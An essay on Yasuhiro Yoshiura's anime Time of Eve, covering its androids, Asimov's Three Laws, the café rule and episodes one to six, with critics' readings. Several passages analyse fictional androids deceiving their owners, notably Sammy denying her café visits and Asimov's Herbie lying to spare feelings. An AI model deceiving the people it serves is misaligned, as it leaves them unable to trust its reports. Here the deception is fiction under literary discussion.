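# Time of Eve: Yasuhiro Yoshiura's anime about androids, the Three Laws and a café that bans telling humans from machines

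## The story's world, its rules and how the series came to be made (up to 2008)

*Time of Eve* (in Japanese, *Eve no Jikan*) is a Japanese science-fiction anime in six short episodes. Yasuhiro Yoshiura wrote and directed it, released it on the internet between August 2008 and September 2009, and re-edited it into a cinema film in 2010. The story takes place in "the future, probably Japan", according to the synopsis on Apple TV. Robots have been around for a long time, but androids, which look human, have only just come into use. Rikuo Sakisaka, a high-school student, lives with his family and their household android, Sammy. In the log of Sammy's movements, Rikuo finds a detour that nobody ordered and a line of text he can't explain: "Are you enjoying the Time of Eve?" He and his school friend Masakazu Masaki follow the recorded route to a café called Time of Eve. Its owner is a young woman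 named Nagi, and her one rule is that nobody inside distinguishes between humans and robots.

Most of what follows is people drinking coffee and talking. The rules that apply to robots and their owners everywhere outside the café give the talk some tension.

### The Three Laws

The androids obey the Three Laws of Robotics, which the American writer Isaac Asimov devised for the stories in *I, Robot* (1950). In plain words:

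1. A robot must not harm a human, and must not let a human come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must do what humans tell it to do, unless that would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that would break the First or the Second Law.

The "unless" clauses rank the Laws. Suppose an owner tells an android to stay in the kitchen, and a child in the next room starts to choke. The Second Law requires the android to stay, but the First Law ranks higher and also forbids harm through inaction, so the android leaves the kitchen. Now suppose the owner sends it into a burning shed, with nobody inside, to rescue a bicycle. The android goes even though it will probably lose its body, because its own survival ranks last. It must obey even a spiteful or idle order, as long as no human gets hurt. Nakamura (2017) therefore interprets the Laws as an absolute hierarchy of humans over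 robots in *Emancipation in postmodernity*, a doctoral thesis on political thought in anime.

The ranking of the Laws does not determine which order an android should obey when two humans give opposite orders and neither order endangers anyone. The last episode depends on how the story fills that gap. The Laws also do not determine what an android does when it has no orders to follow. Sammy's detour hurts nobody and, as far as Rikuo can tell, disobeys nobody, but it still disturbs him. People in this world evidently expect androids to do nothing on their own initiative, which is more than the Laws require.

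### Rings, tomatoes and android-holics

In addition to Asimov's Three Laws, the country's own law requires every android to display a status ring, a ring of light above its head, at all times. Nakamura describes it as a kind of hologram that also shows the android's current mode, green for active and red for standby. The ring is necessary because androids otherwise look just like people.

At home, androids also sound like machines. Nakamura analyses an early scene between Rikuo and Sammy in which Sammy begins each reply with a beep and speaks in a flat voice and very formal Japanese. Rikuo hardly uses sentences. He says "Question", cancels it, and then says "Coffee", much as one would give a computer voice commands.

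Accounts differ on who makes people treat androids as household appliances. Nakamura writes that the authorities require it. The synopsis on Apple TV calls it common sense that took hold under the influence of the Ethics Committee, the story's anti-robot organisation. The Consulate-General of Japan in Vancouver's press sheet for the film, *Time of EVE*, also describes public mores that the Committee enforces. Custom seems the better reading, since the ring is the only specific legal duty Nakamura names apart from the Three Laws. On that reading, an android who sits in the café without a ring is breaking the law, while a human who thanks her is only doing something embarrassing.

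According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Time of Eve* entry, the Committee began as an extremist group, and about ten years before the story its actions injured a human being, in what the characters know as the Tokisaka Incident. It is only now becoming active again. The audience mostly sees it through advertisements on television and street screens, with the slogan "Do you eat machine-made tomato?" Although the Committee wants people to fear robots, the slogan seems to appeal to distaste for food that no human grew. The Committee can also draw on real worries. Some characters are afraid that robots will take people's jobs, and a news item in the background mentions a plan to bring android teachers into schools over the next five years.

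People who grow too fond of androids are called android-holics in the English versions and *dori-kei* in Japanese slang. Kureha (呉羽, 2024), in *ロボットユーザーへのステレオタイプ・偏見の問題*, a Japanese article on prejudice against robot users, explains *dori-kei* as short for a clinical-sounding phrase, *andoroido seishin izonshō*, roughly "android psychological dependence". The term applies to young people who treat androids as if they were human. In the series, a television crew asks passers-by what they think of such people. One finds them creepy and wants them to go away, and another supposes that they must be lonely and have no friends.

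Kureha distinguishes between stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination, which these interviews tend to confuse. A stereotype is the belief that everyone in a group shares a trait, in this case loneliness. It becomes prejudice when a feeling such as disgust or pity accompanies it, and discrimination when people act on that feeling. The remark about having no friends is at least a stereotype, and the one about creepiness is prejudice. Kureha also points out that the series never establishes whether the illness exists. It has a medical name and appears in the news, but no character cites research on how androids affect their owners, so the diagnosis may be pseudoscience.

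Nakamura is less cautious here, and describes people who are addicted to androids and have trouble forming normal relationships with other humans. The news programmes in the story present the condition this way. Since the audience learns about it from those programmes and from gossip, Kureha's caution seems justified.

The label affects Rikuo whether or not the condition is real. In the opening minutes his sister turns on the television, sees a report on android-holics and tells him to be careful. From then on he keeps hearing the word at home, at school and in the street, and keeps checking his own behaviour for symptoms. Nakamura reads this as an illustration of the French philosopher Michel Foucault's view of power, in which people police themselves once experts and newspapers have told them what is normal. Even without the theory, one can see that the label lets people keep track of each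 other, much as the ring lets them keep track of androids.

### The wording of the house rule

English versions of the café's rule differ. Nakamura and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction both give it as "no discrimination between humans and robots", and the Japan Media Arts Festival's *14th Animation Division Jury Selections* page has a similar phrase. Apple TV's version is that humans and robots "are to be treated the same". A plot summary accompanying Ishizawa's (2022) interview with Yoshiura, in *Go beyond seeing robots as "monster"*, describes the café as forbidding "any distinction" between the two.

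The last of these is closest to the Japanese. Kureha gives the rule as 「人間とロボットを区別しない」, *ningen to robotto o kubetsu shinai*. It forbids *kubetsu*, which means distinguishing one kind of thing from another. Japanese has a separate word for unfair discrimination, *sabetsu* (差別), and Kureha uses it in the next sentence for what robots suffer in the world outside. "Discrimination between" is not exactly a mistranslation, because in careful English to discriminate between two wines is to tell them apart, but few people will hear it that way in a story about prejudice.

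The two versions of the rule, one against discrimination and one against making distinctions, require different conduct. A waiter who knows that a customer is an android could serve her the same coffee as everyone else, at the same price and with the same courtesy, and still ask which company made her. His question would break the rule against making distinctions, even though he hadn't discriminated against her.

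Dialogue in the series supports the stricter reading. When Rikuo asks Akiko, a talkative regular, what has happened to her status ring, she answers that it is off, and that she would be breaking the rule if she did not look human. That answer would make little sense if the rule only required fair treatment, because customers could treat an android fairly while her ring was showing. A rule against distinguishing androids from humans has to exclude the ring, which exists to make that distinction. Rikuo starts to object that robot law requires the ring, but Akiko cuts him off.

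Human customers also lose their usual proof of being human. Outside the café, people without a ring are assumed to be human and never have to think about it. Inside, the absence of a ring proves nothing, so Rikuo has no better way than Akiko to show that he is human. Nagi supports the rule with arrangements at the door that prevent customers from following one another home to find out who is human. Customers can still wonder, and Rikuo and Masaki do so almost constantly.

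### Asimov, a sitcom and a single room

Yoshiura told Ishizawa that when he was small his parents bought him an illustrated series of children's science fiction from the publisher Iwasaki Shoten, which included *I, Robot* under the title "The Crazy Robot". He admired the book because its robots do things that look strange to the humans around them but follow logically from the Laws. Despite the title, the robots are not crazy, nor are they what he calls "monsters".

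"Runaround", one of the stories in the book, shows how this works. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium, and it ends up circling the selenium pool, singing scraps of Gilbert and Sullivan. The robot is still following the Laws, though it seems to have broken down. The engineers gave the order casually, which made it weak, and the manufacturer had strengthened the robot's drive to protect itself because the model was expensive. The pool is dangerous to approach, so the robot circles at the distance where the order and that drive balance. One of the engineers frees it by putting himself in danger, which brings in the First Law and overrides both.

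In Full Frontal's *interview yasuhiro yoshiura*, Yoshiura says the Asimov plots he likes best follow the same pattern, in which a robot behaves bizarrely, trouble follows, and the robot turns out to have had its reasons. He was talking about a later film, *Sing a Bit of Harmony* (2021), but the description also fits the opening of *Time of Eve*, where Sammy's log is the bizarre behaviour. He also says that he tries to reproduce or adapt on screen what Asimov imagined.

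The idea for the café came from *Aquatic Language* (*Mizu no Kotoba*), a 2002 short about people having conversations in one shop. Yoshiura made it as an independent film-maker, and it won several festival awards. He had started in computer graphics after falling for the landscapes of the 1993 computer game *Myst*. Short films by the animator Kōji Morimoto, who placed hand-drawn characters in three-dimensional settings, then drew him towards anime. He also acted in plays at university, and *Aquatic Language* combined the two interests. Yoshiura told A. H. (2014), in *Terrestrial Language*, that he had wanted to animate a play, that he thought the idea would work as a series, and that *Time of Eve* grew out of it.

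Yoshiura's two accounts of how the series began do not quite agree. He told A. H. that it was "born out of restrictions". Someone had asked him for an animated series, and as an independent director with limited means, he thought a single location would take less effort than moving the camera around. He then looked for a story that would suit one room and thought of Asimov's robots. Eight years later, he told Ishizawa that *Time of Eve* came from a desire to tell a story like Asimov's. He described the single setting as one of the things he did out of youthful ambition, to go a little beyond what the commercial industry would normally accept.

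Both accounts can be true. The earlier one is more specific about the order of events, and in it Yoshiura admits that he had no theme to begin with, which directors do not often do. Still, a writer looking for a story that fits in one room will find the sort he has known since childhood. Stories about robots that obey the Laws suit that setting well because their puzzles are about motive, which two people can work out at a table.

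Yoshiura wanted a lighter tone than Asimov's. He told Ishizawa that he borrowed sitcom elements from *Osama no Restaurant*, a 1995 television series by Koki Mitani about restaurant staff, and added the emotional confusion of adolescence, which he regards as typical of anime. The sitcom model gave him regular customers with habits and running jokes, and it let each episode focus on one or two of them while the others stay in the background.

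The single set also affected how the audience learns about the wider world. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that much of the world-building happens in the background, on computer screens and in news programmes that run while the characters talk, and that this leaves a sense of seeing only part of a bigger story. It also saves money, because a street interview on a television can introduce a social panic that would otherwise have to be animated.

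The team was very small by industry standards. According to Full Frontal, Studio Rikka, the credited studio, was a name Yoshiura adopted for his freelance work. His collaborators included the producer Tom Nagae, the composer Tohru Okada and the character designer Ryusuke Chayama, and DIRECTIONS, Inc. produced the series with him. But he wrote and directed every episode himself, and years later he told Full Frontal that he still wished he could hand more of the work to others.

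Yoshiura recalls that artificial intelligence then interested hardly anyone except science-fiction fans, and that people often told him *Time of Eve* felt like an old science-fiction novel. He released it online, where an episode did not have to fill a television slot, and the running times vary between about 15 and 27 minutes. The first episode went up on Yahoo! Japan on 1 August 2008, and the American streaming site Crunchyroll carried it with English and French subtitles shortly afterwards. The second episode followed in October, the third in December and the fourth in May 2009.

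## Episodes 1 to 3 (2008): androids that lie and customers nobody can identify

Rikuo and Masaki get something wrong about an android in each of the first three episodes. The way Nagi runs the café makes such mistakes hard to avoid.

### The locked door and the change of voice

Inside the café, androids switch off their status rings, and nothing else in their appearance distinguishes them from humans. When a customer leaves, the door locks for two minutes. An android presumably has to turn her ring back on once she reaches the street, and the lock gives her time to leave before anyone inside can follow her and see it.

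The lock doesn't protect customers on their way in. Random Curiosity, an anime blog that summarised episode 1 during the original run, describes how an android pushes past the boys at the street door. A few minutes later they spot him inside with no ring, and they know he is an android only because they saw him arrive. Neither of them has ever seen an android without a ring. According to Eve no Jikan Wiki's *Akiko*, a fan-written account of the episode, Masaki reasons that if all the customers are following the house rule, all of them could be androids. Most of them could also be human, and the boys can't ask because the rule forbids it. Masaki guesses that the café operates in a legal "grey zone".

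Switching off the rings would do little to hide the androids if they kept talking as they do at home. Nakamura compares Sammy's beeps and stiff formality in the kitchen with the way Akiko talks in the café. Outside the café, androids speak at a fixed volume, pitch and speed, and they hardly gesture or change expression. In the café they laugh, cry, sigh and grunt, speak casually or politely as the situation demands, and pause when they aren't sure what to say.

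Nakamura's example comes from Rikuo's second visit, when he already knows that Akiko is an android. She talks fast in a high, lively voice, and is delighted when he tells her that she is completely different here. Rikuo talks differently too. He sits next to her, leans in and chats as he would with a friend, but before asking about her ring he says "Question", the cue he uses with Sammy. Akiko just answers "Yeah." The slip shows that half of the machine-like talk at home is his, and that people who grew up giving androids one-word commands have had little chance to hear how else they can speak.

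Akiko may be lively in the café only because she is following an order. TV Tropes, a fan-edited catalogue of storytelling devices, notes that the robots interpret the sign at the café's entrance as an order. The Second Law would then oblige them to follow it, and acting lively would be another of Akiko's tasks. Her remark that she has to look human to keep the rule fits this explanation.

Still, an order to pass for human doesn't specify what kind of human to be. Akiko talks almost constantly and Sammy is shy in the café, yet both pass for human. Ganriki's review of the film singles out a shot in which Sammy looks into a mirror with her ring on, switches the ring off and lets down her hair. She looks more like someone getting home from work than someone following an instruction. The sign may well give the androids permission they would otherwise lack, but it doesn't fully explain how they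 use it.

### Akiko's umbrella

Akiko is asleep at the counter when the boys first come in. She wakes, asks to join them and introduces the regulars very quickly, almost forgetting to include herself. When Rikuo asks her whether she has seen a female android around, Nagi cuts him off with "Breaking rules disturbs everyone" and stalks back to the counter with the boys' coffee still in her hand.

Masaki then finds a way around the rule. He asks Akiko whether her household has an android, which doesn't require her to say whether anyone in the café is one. She says it does, and explains that she comes to the café because she can talk freely and learn how others feel. She says humans and androids are family to her, but although they look alike, they are quite different inside, and she wonders what the other thinks of her. The boys decide that she must be an android-holic, and a nice one.

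The next day it rains, and a row of androids waits in the school corridor with umbrellas. One student grabs his umbrella, shoves his bag into his android's arms and walks off. Then Rikuo sees Akiko with a ring above her head. She looks at the boys for a few seconds without expression, then runs to her master, a student there, and hands him his umbrella.

Akiko never lied to them. Her household does have an android, and she is that android. Masaki's question failed because he assumed that someone with an android at home must be its owner. The rest of what she told them is also true, but "the other", whose opinion of her she wonders about, is human.

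The two accounts of the episode differ on what Rikuo concludes from this. In the Eve no Jikan Wiki version, he realises that humans and androids are all the same on the inside. In Random Curiosity's version, he realises that he should have taken Akiko's words in reverse, as an android's thoughts about humans. The second version fits the dialogue better, since Akiko had just said that the two are different inside. She is curious about humans because she doesn't assume that they are like her.

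Rikuo had been relying on rings and manner to identify androids, and the ring was already no help in the café. Akiko sounds blank or lively depending on where she is, so he was also wrong to assume that androids sound blank because there is nothing more to them. Her blankness at school is evidence of how androids behave in front of their owners, but he can learn very little from it about what she is capable of. He may also know little about what Sammy is capable of, since he has only heard her speak at home.

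An android's tone of voice, whether flat or lively, doesn't prove whether she feels anything. Fans were already arguing about this in August 2008 in Courbet's thread *Eve no Jikan / Time of Eve* on Anime News Network's forum. A viewer called HellKorn thought the first episode had already established that machines can have minds and emotions like ours. That goes a little too far if the only evidence is Akiko's charm. Her smile after she walks past the boys' window at school is better evidence, because they can't see it and the café's rule doesn't apply there.

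The audience has no better evidence than Rikuo does about who is an android. Another viewer in the thread, Jedi General, admitted taking her for "a hyperactive human girl", and Courbet asked whether Nagi was an android too.

chaostangent's *Exploring Eve no Jikan (Time of Eve)*, an essay from 2010 on the technology in the story, brings up the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed, and points out that it measures whether a machine can imitate a human. In Turing's imitation game, a judge questions a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. Akiko would probably do well at it, but in the café the judge would be breaking the rule by trying.

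### Whether Sammy may lie

Sammy was in the school corridor too, a few yards away with an umbrella, but Rikuo didn't notice her. At home that evening, still dripping wet, she serves him coffee that tastes exactly like the café's blend. He never told her to change it, and she says she thought it would please him. Rikuo starts to panic and asks why she is imitating humans. She replies that she is an android, not a human.

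The Three Laws allow Sammy to make better coffee, but she also denies having visited the café moments after serving Rikuo its blend. In episode 2, Rikuo insists to Masaki that Sammy can't have gone there on her own. Masaki has him recite the Three Laws, and they notice that none forbids lying.

A blog review of the second episode, *EVE no Jikan* (2008), points out that the Laws do require obedience. So whether Sammy may lie depends on exactly what Rikuo says to her.

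Suppose Rikuo asks Sammy, "Did you go to the café?" The Second Law covers orders, and this is a question. Even if an owner's question counts as an order to answer, as it nearly does in Rikuo's home, where he announces questions and cancels them like commands, a false answer would obey that order. The lie breaches the Second Law only if the question also contains an unspoken order to answer truthfully. People usually do mean that when they ask something, but a casual order had little force in "Runaround", and an unspoken one should have less. Sammy could then lie to protect herself under the Third Law, since an owner who learns that his android goes out alone might have her reset or replaced.

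Now suppose he says, "Tell me truthfully whether you went." This is plainly an order, and fear for herself no longer excuses her. She has to tell him unless the truth would harm him.

The question is then whether being upset counts as harm, which the First Law does not define. chaostangent thinks the obvious meaning is physical harm, but notes that the word could also cover emotional harm or slow damage, such as harm to the environment. chaostangent is reluctant to include emotions, predicting "very petulant robots" that would worry constantly about everyone's feelings. Including them would create a worse problem for Rikuo, because the First Law would not only allow Sammy to lie when the truth would upset him but require it, even if he had ordered her not to. He could never again rely on a comforting answer from her.

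Asimov had written that story in 1941. In "Liar!", a robot company accidentally builds a robot, Herbie, that can read minds. Herbie tells the company's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, that the colleague she secretly loves also loves her. He tells the mathematician Peter Bogert that the director, Alfred Lanning, has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. Both statements are false. Calvin learns the truth when the colleague tells her he is getting married, and Bogert learns it when he insults Lanning, thinking he is about to replace him.

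When Lanning and Bogert question Herbie together about the resignation, he goes silent, because either answer would hurt one of them. Calvin realizes that the First Law forbids harm of any kind, and that a robot that reads minds knows how much disappointment or a bruised ego hurts. She then asks Herbie what went wrong in his construction. He knows, but the two men would feel humiliated if a machine solved the problem for them, and they would also suffer if it withheld the solution. Calvin orders him to speak, but he can't. She keeps repeating the dilemma until his mind breaks down.

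Sammy faces a milder version of Herbie's dilemma. The truth would frighten Rikuo, who panicked over a cup of coffee, but her denial leaves him suspicious and unhappy too. Unlike Herbie, she doesn't collapse, perhaps because she can't read minds and can only guess at the harm. The episode also leaves open the possibility that hurt feelings don't count as harm for the androids in this story, and that she lied for some other reason.

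Shimei, an elderly regular, offers Rikuo a third explanation. He says people sometimes keep secrets to protect those dearest to them. The *EVE no Jikan* review treats this as an application of the First Law, but that law protects all humans equally, while Shimei is talking about affection for particular people. If Sammy lied out of such affection, the Laws allowed the lie but weren't the reason for it.

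The review also suggests that an android must be capable of anguish to understand that it can cause anguish, which seems hasty. A doctor can know that kidney stones hurt without ever having had one, and Sammy could have learned what upsets Rikuo by watching the family. What she tells Nagi is stronger evidence that she has feelings.

Rikuo hears about that by accident. Chie, the small girl whom Shimei looks after, has stolen his glasses, and without them he can't recognise his own android, Sammy, from two feet away. He discusses whether androids lie while she sits in the same room, talking to Nagi. Nagi has the glasses, and she hasn't lied either; she says she kept them because he hadn't asked for them. When he puts them on and sees Sammy, she runs out and the door locks behind her.

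That gives Nagi two minutes. She tells Rikuo that Sammy was at a loss when she first came but gradually opened up. Sammy talks about the mother who buys her clothes, about occasional nightmares, and about the boy who stopped playing the piano. She wants to make a good cup of coffee. She also worries about whether the things she does are right or wrong, which suggests that the Laws don't settle everything for her. Nakamura notices that Rikuo repeats the words "open up" and "worries", as though he had never thought of applying them to Sammy. When the door unlocks, Rikuo decides not to go after her. At home he thanks her and says that the coffee tastes great.

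### Koji and Rina

In episode 3, Nagi introduces the boys to Koji and Rina, two regulars who behave like any couple. Rikuo and Masaki assume that one is human and the other an android, and that Koji is probably the human, an android-holic with an android girlfriend. Ganriki also describes him as Rina's "human partner", perhaps to avoid spoiling the surprise. The couple quarrel during the conversation, and each boy goes off to console one of them.

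Koji turns out to be an android whose owner prefers his company to that of human men. He came to the café to learn how to be a better boyfriend to her. He took Rina for a human woman much like his owner and got to know her for practice, but then he began to like her for herself. He hides that he is an android because he thinks Rina would leave him if she knew.

Rina is also an android, and has more to hide. She was a bodyguard to an important man, who had her illegally modified for sex. An assassination attempt on him damaged her right leg, and he abandoned her. She can't go to the manufacturer for repairs without exposing the modification, and as an android without an owner she is on the run from the authorities. The leg still twitches, and Rikuo discovers that she is an android when a panel on it opens and shows the machinery inside. She believes Koji is human and fears he will abandon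 her too.

The boys now know more about the couple than the couple know about each other. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction observes that even customers who seem close are unsure of one another, and here that includes androids. Koji and Rina evidently have no signal or special sense for recognising their own kind, a possibility the earlier episodes had left open. They make the same mistake about each other that Rikuo made about Akiko, though they have spent far more time together.

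This causes trouble for the Three Laws, which only work if an android can recognise a human. Outside the café, the ring identifies androids to each other as well as to people. Inside, Rina and Koji are both androids, but each believes the other is human and so has to treat the other's wishes as orders. If he tells her to go home and she tells him to stay, both must obey, although no human has given an order.

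It also makes their kindness harder to interpret. Each thinks the other is a human they must keep from harm, so a sceptic could attribute all their tenderness to the First Law. But the Law doesn't require an android to seek out one particular person's company, or to dread losing it. Koji began the relationship to serve his owner, who gets no obvious benefit from his growing fondness for Rina. That looks like affection, but as long as he believes Rina is human, he can't show that he would treat an android the same way.

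Rikuo tells Rina about the coffee. He says he was angry with Sammy at first, then "just a little bit happy", even though she isn't human. He urges Rina to tell Koji what she wants to say, "Even if it's to a human being!" He evidently still thinks Koji is human. Then he mutters that he can't believe what he is saying and wonders whether he has become an android-holic.

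## Episodes 4 to 6 and the film (2009 to 2010): abandonment, attachment and an order to be silent

Everyone Rikuo has warmed to at the café so far looks human. In episode 4, released online in May 2009, an early-model robot with a plainly mechanical body comes in. He is falling apart and can barely move or talk.

### The robot without a name

The café is unusually empty that day, so Rikuo and Masaki have to make conversation with him, and the house rule requires them to act as if they notice nothing odd. According to Elements of Madness' *Yasuhiro Yoshiura's techo-drama "Time of EVE"* (2024), a review of the film's reissue, he tells everyone that he is an eight-year-old child, and the boys can't contradict him without breaking the rule. They politely ask his name. He searches his memory, finds nothing and hits a processing error. The same thing happens with the address where he worked and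 the name of the child he looked after. He does remember that there was a family, and that those were happier times. Drunken Anime Blog's *The Torment of Being Nameless in Time of Eve* (2018) notes that the details are missing rather than blurred. He rattles and vents steam, the boys try frantically to comfort him, and he shuts down.

Nagi works out what happened. Owners must pay a substantial fee to get rid of a robot, and some illegally avoid it by wiping the robot's personal data, scratching out its serial number and abandoning it. This robot's owners erased his name because it could have led back to them. They probably bore him no more malice than someone who takes the number plates off a car before dumping it. Character lists for the series give his name as Katoran.

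The Three Laws don't protect him, because they place duties on robots but not on owners, and they rank his survival below any order to go away and stay away. His owner did break a rule, but it concerns a payment.

Ganriki thinks the episode plays the old robot for laughs for too long. Drunken Anime Blog's author found the same scene both silly and heartbreaking, and cried. A commenter on that post suggests it might be both because the laughter covers embarrassment, as when someone walks in with a stigma he can't hide and nobody knows what to do. That seems a good defence of the comedy, though it doesn't justify the scene's length.

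Viewers who felt for Rina when a panel opened in her leg could still see a woman's face. The old robot has no human face to prompt their pity. The evidence that he has an inner life is also weaker than it was for Sammy. A failed memory search would explain his errors, and a machine can fail without suffering. Elements of Madness compares him to a person whose mind is deteriorating, but nobody doubts that a human patient has an inner life. His wish to be remembered is better evidence, because a memory fault wouldn't obviously produce it.

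He also makes the house rule harder to follow. The boys could follow it with Akiko by not asking whether she was human or android, but they know what he is as soon as the door opens and can only pretend that they don't. They can still treat him as kindly as they would anyone else, which is roughly the rule in its looser English translations.

### Shimei, Chie and the piano

In episode 5 (July 2009), Masaki has heard about an experimental android that can raise human children, and he correctly suspects that it is Shimei. Shimei is a prototype on a secret trial in public, and he is raising Chie, who is about four. She likes to announce that she is a cat, and she steals people's things so that they will play with her. Once a month he leaves her with other people while he goes for maintenance. She doesn't understand why he goes, and doesn't know that he is an android. He admits it only when she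 and Nagi can't hear.

Rikuo comes to the café alone on one of these days and starts questioning Chie about it, until Akiko stops him. When Shimei defended Sammy's lie to Rikuo in episode 2, Shimei was keeping a similar protective secret himself.

The Three Laws make it hard to build a robot parent. Chie is human, and the Second Law sets no minimum age for giving orders. Taken literally, it would oblige Shimei to skip his maintenance if she told him to stay. He could refuse some of her orders to prevent long-term harm, since a robot that breaks down can't look after a child. But parents also refuse many requests that would do no harm. Shimei's designers must have given him some way to rank one person's orders above another's, or he couldn't do the job. The series doesn't explain how he manages, but a rule of that kind decides what happens to Masaki's robot in episode 6.

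Rikuo's own trouble in this episode is the piano. He won the grand prize at a competition where a robot appeared as guest pianist, and then he gave up playing. Masaki ridiculed the decision. Rikuo was most disturbed that the robot's performance had moved him, but he never told Masaki this.

A technically perfect performance alone might not have bothered Rikuo much, but the robot's playing moved him. If the feeling in music comes from the player, then either the robot felt something or Rikuo had misunderstood what he was doing when he played. He falls asleep in the café and wakes to find Sammy at the piano. He tells her that he stopped playing because he would have hated it if she had mastered the instrument, and that he no longer cares. Then he plays, and Shimei, back from his appointment, thanks him. Rikuo still doesn't know whether robots feel anything when they play, but he no longer needs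 to know in order to play himself.

The audience never hears the performance that moved him. A critic who has analysed the soundtrack argues that the series raises the same problem through its own music. Most of the score comes from MIDI, in which a computer stores which notes should sound and when, so no musician need have played the piece. In the opening, glitchy electronic music accompanies a giant screen that traces a message spreading from android to android. The critic thinks this music, which many listeners would dismiss as background, suits androids who are becoming conscious better than an orchestra would, because an orchestra would give them ready-made human feelings.

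His best example lasts about twenty seconds. When Rikuo finds the strange line in Sammy's log, a marimba pattern swells into rich chords and a wordless female voice, while other chords in a conflicting key sweep across them. The passage returns when Rikuo realises that Akiko had been talking about humans from an android's point of view. The critic hears the clash of keys as two kinds of being living side by side, neither absorbed into the other. He makes a similar case for the café's light bossa nova, which resembles the piped music of Japanese coffee shops. He suggests that androids might enjoy this supposedly soulless music because it has so little human presence in it, and that Rikuo may be learning to hear depth there too. He also argues that listeners accept sampled bongos as sampled, rather than hearing them as a failed imitation of a man playing bongos.

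This agrees well with what Yoshiura told Ishizawa about robots in science fiction who long to be human. He always thought, "What's wrong with being a robot?", and he doesn't let his own robots express that wish without a very good reason. The argument explains the sound of the score less well, since electronic music was also a practical choice for a tiny team. It also doesn't quite fit Rikuo's case. The robot at the competition performed for an audience, so Rikuo wasn't upset by music without a player.

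### Why Tex stops talking, and why he starts

Episode 6 (September 2009) opens with Masaki as a small boy whose parents are separating. He takes his troubles to the household robot, THX, whom he calls Tex. The name comes from George Lucas's film *THX 1138* (1971). Tex, like the robot in episode 4, is an old model that nobody could mistake for a human. He listens and offers rather logical thoughts. Masaki's father, a senior official of the Ethics Committee, overhears them, orders Tex never to speak again and tells his son that the robot is broken.

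Nakamura attributes the order to the father's worry about the boy's attachment, while The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the father resentful. He could well be both, since he had just heard a robot comforting his son about his parents' marriage. Masaki doesn't know about the order and takes the silence as a betrayal. He grows up distrusting robots and telling people that his family doesn't have one.

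By this point Masaki has stopped going to the café. Rikuo tells him at school that Nagi and the regulars, including Sammy, are hoping he'll come back. "So what? It's a houseroid," Masaki says, using the story's word for a household android. Rikuo agrees that Sammy is one but evidently doesn't see why that should matter. Masaki coldly tells Rikuo that he has changed.

Masaki decides to report the café to his father, but when he gets home Tex is gone. Rikuo then calls to ask for his help, because Masaki knows robot law and an old robot has turned up at the café and put a message on the television telling them to close. Masaki arrives and finds that the robot is Tex. Tex is more or less a secretary to Masaki's father, so he knew that the Committee was sending undercover androids to find places where humans and androids mix improperly. One of them walks in while Masaki is telling the others about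 his childhood. Tex speaks for the first time in years and accuses the visitor of being an android with his ring illegally switched off.

The Second Law obliges Tex to obey both the father, who ordered him to be silent, and the son, Masaki, who told him to talk. Asimov's wording doesn't settle which human to obey, but according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, robots in this story give priority to orders from parents. Tex stays silent for years because the father's order overrides Masaki's, however often Masaki repeats it.

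The First Law outranks a parent's order, so when the visitor's arrival puts Masaki under threat, Tex has to act despite having been told to keep quiet. Because the café's rule hides who is human, Masaki is the only person present whom Tex knows for certain to be one. Masaki works this out and realises that Tex must be speaking to protect him.

The visitor is an android too, so he can't hurt anybody if the First Law binds him. The danger must come from the humans who sent him, and the Committee's actions have injured someone before. Tex would have to foresee that an inspection leads to a report, the report to some kind of retribution, and the retribution to Masaki getting hurt. chaostangent calls this "quite a stretch" for a machine, but adds that any machine able to follow the Laws would already need very complex reasoning.

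When the visitor hurries away, Tex falls silent again in the middle of what he is saying. The First Law had only suspended the father's order, which applies again once the danger has passed. Presumably only the father can withdraw it.

Masaki is happy to have heard Tex and frustrated that he still obeys. Rikuo tells his friend that Tex will talk someday, even if it may be impossible now. "You might be right," Masaki answers. Sammy listens in tears at the back of the café.

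### Whether the logic holds

Masaki lost his closest friend while his family was breaking up, and he hasn't trusted a robot since. If his grief counts as harm, the First Law should have overridden the order on the first night, because Tex, by staying silent, was letting a human come to harm.

The simplest answer is that the First Law covers only physical injury. chaostangent assumes that Tex doesn't count emotional harm, and this makes most of the plot consistent. Tex stays silent while a child is merely miserable and speaks when the child may be in danger. It also means that the First Law didn't require the robot who once comforted Masaki to do so, and he deserves credit for it.

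Another answer is that grief does count as harm, but Tex accepted the father's judgement about it. The Ethics Committee holds that attachment to robots is bad for people, and a robot unsure of his grasp of child psychology might believe that talking would hurt Masaki more in the long run. This reading is reasonable for the first night, but it gets less reasonable with every year that Tex lives with an unhappy boy. And if an owner can decide for a robot what counts as harm, the First Law no longer protects anyone from the owner.

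In Asimov's "Runaround", a robot's behavior depends on both the strength of an order and the size of the danger to itself. Applying the same idea to human safety suggests a compromise, in which a very firm order might outweigh a slow and uncertain harm to a human, though not an immediate one. But this would put the Second Law above the First, at least for small harms.

Exposing the visitor protects Masaki, but what Tex then says to Masaki keeps no one safe, which makes it harder to explain than his silence. Masaki, crying, asks Tex what he was thinking all those years and begs him to speak. Tex stammers, "I couldn't speak to you", and says that he always wanted to be on Masaki's side.

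Masaki's plea may supply the permission. If the First Law suspends the father's order for as long as the danger lasts, the highest-ranking order left is Masaki's order to speak, and the Second Law would require Tex to answer. This depends on the suspension covering everything Tex says in that time. As worded, though, the Second Law sets an order aside only where it conflicts with the First, and keeping quiet about his feelings wouldn't have put Masaki in danger.

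In both Nakamura's account and that of The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Tex speaks to Masaki before the danger is over. This timing also matters, because Tex would simply be disobeying if the visitor had already gone.

It is also unclear how Tex could write the message on the television screen. The father forbade speech, so writing may not have broken his order, but then Tex could have written to Masaki at any time. If the order also covered writing, the First Law must have begun to override it before Masaki reached the café, when Tex could only suppose that some of the people there were human. That is possible, but none of the accounts of the scene mentions it.

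Yoshiura told Ishizawa that he modelled the film on Western science-fiction novels, that it "sticks to robot logic", and that his characters have reasons for everything they do. The main turns of the episode meet that standard well. Tex's silence, his outburst and his return to silence all follow from the Laws, the priority for parents and a physical reading of harm. His words to Masaki follow only on a generous reading. Yoshiura also said his films don't have many tear-jerking scenes, which is surprising given this one.

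### What the film added

At the end of episode 6, the Committee puts its investigation on hold, and a new customer whom the audience doesn't see enters the café. It wasn't clear that this was the end of the series, and the *EVE no Jikan* blog titled its review that September "Completed?"

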